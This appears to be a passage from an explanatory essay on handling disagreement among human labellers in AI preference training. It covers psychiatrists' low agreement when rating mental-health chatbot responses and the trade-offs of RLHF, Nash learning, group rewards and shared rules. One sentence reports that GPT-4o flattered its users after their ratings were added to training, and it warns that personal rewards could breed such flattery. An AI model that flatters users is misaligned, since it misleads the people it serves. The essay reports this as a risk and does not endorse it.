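A developer who treats disagreement between labellers as error will want to average it out, which is right for some questions. Two labellers who disagree about a legal deadline can't both be correct, and neither can two who disagree about how to apply a company's standard for a good assistant, if the standard is clear enough. Averaging is harder to defend when people disagree because they have different aims.

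Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, tested whether three certified psychiatrists would agree with one another. The researchers wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models produced 360 responses. Each psychiatrist rated every response on eight aspects of safety and quality, using the same rubric.

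The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings have little in common, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight aspects. Researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable value. On one aspect, another measure of agreement was negative (−0.20), which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

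Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. The average of their ratings might correspond to a response that none of them would give, such as one that is too cautious to keep a suicidal person talking and not cautious enough to get them help.

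This is good evidence that training and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement. It is weaker evidence about comparisons, because the psychiatrists rated responses one at a time. If one psychiatrist gives every response a point less than the others do, their ratings will differ but their choices between two responses won't. Comparisons might therefore have shown more agreement, though they couldn't remove a real conflict between safety and engagement. Three raters are also too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists.

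Disagreement also follows patterns in larger groups. Jafari and colleagues cite an earlier dataset of safety judgements, DICES, in which people's demographic characteristics helped to predict how they disagreed. Those characteristics would not have helped if the disagreement had been random error.

### What the remedies need and what they give up

There are several ways to handle real disagreement, and they would treat the court example differently:

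| Method | What it needs | Result in the court example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Anonymous comparisons | B, if C is common enough in the data | A result that doesn't depend on which answers people saw |
| Modelling hidden differences | Ideally, several linked choices from each person | Shows that A divides people, but doesn't pick a winner | A single score that settles everything |
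| Nash learning | A model that compares answers, and two competing policies | A | The interests of the 40% |
| Separate rewards | Labels linked to groups or individuals | A for some people, B for others | Some privacy, and one standard for everyone |
| Shared rules | Time for people to discuss and agree | Depends on the rules | The detail in individual choices |

Modelling hidden differences means predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that people may disagree. However, one anonymous comparison per person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or two equal groups have strong, opposite preferences, because both produce a 50–50 split. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. For example, if people who choose court over the dispute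 service also tend to choose firm letters over gentle ones, they can be identified as a group. How long someone takes to choose may also help show how strongly they feel.

Keeping track of which labeller made each choice seems an easy improvement, since most labellers already judge many pairs. But the developer must still decide what to do about the differences between labellers. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Whether the first answer is better because its value is spread more equally is a moral question that data cannot settle.

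Nash learning has the best guarantee on average satisfaction, but it does little for minorities. In the court example, a policy that always gives A wins at least half the time against any rival, so the equilibrium policy always recommends court. The 40% who rank A last never get the advice they want.

The voting rule behind Nash learning can also be sensitive to who takes part. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer Model 1 to two other models, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which each model loses to one of the others. If 51% of the voters speak English, the rule always picks Model 1. If 49% do, it picks Model 1 and Model 3 about equally often and Model 2 about 1% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues' own version guards against this by maximising the result for the worst-served group, but they designed it for ranking finished models, so it isn't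 yet a training method.

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) propose giving each user several answers to choose from. They proved that a policy can be trained so that, with k answers, users prefer at least one of them to any rival policy's single answer at least k/(k + 1) of the time. That is 50% with one answer, 67% with two and 75% with three. Ordinary Nash learning may not improve as answers are added, because it can learn to give the majority's favourite every time, and repeating an answer doesn't give users more choice. In the court example, showing A and B together would give everyone their first choice. However, users have more to read, and showing several answers doesn't help when one person's choice affects others, such as when a user asks for help harassing a neighbour.

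The same limit applies to separate rewards. A group or personal reward suits questions of tone, length and how much risk a user wants to take with their own deposit. It requires more data from each group, and with personal rewards the developer has to store each user's preferences. A reward fitted to one person's clicks would probably also train the model to flatter that person, as GPT-4o flattered its users when OpenAI added their ratings to its training.

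If the groups have to share one model, someone must still decide how to combine their rewards. MaxMin-RLHF aims to protect the group that the policy serves worst. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general method, which maximises average benefit while limiting how much any person or group can lose. It assumes that a weighted sum of features can describe everyone's preferences. Setting the limit is an ethical decision, but one that other people can see and object to.

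People who know how the developer will combine their preferences may also misreport them to influence the result. A labeller who mildly prefers B could claim to find A intolerable. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking a person at random and following that person's preferences removes the incentive to lie. In the court example, this method would recommend A 60% of the time and B 40%, so the advice a tenant gets would depend on luck.

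The last option is for people to agree on rules before anyone compares answers. This suits decisions that affect everyone, such as when an assistant should refuse to help, because people can give reasons and change their minds. It takes much more of their time than clicking on an answer, so fewer can take part. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution moves the problem of combining preferences from answers to principles, since people have to agree on the principles and somebody has to resolve conflicts between them. The tenant's advisers might all accept that an assistant should defend people's rights and avoid needless conflict, and still disagree about whether to recommend going to court.
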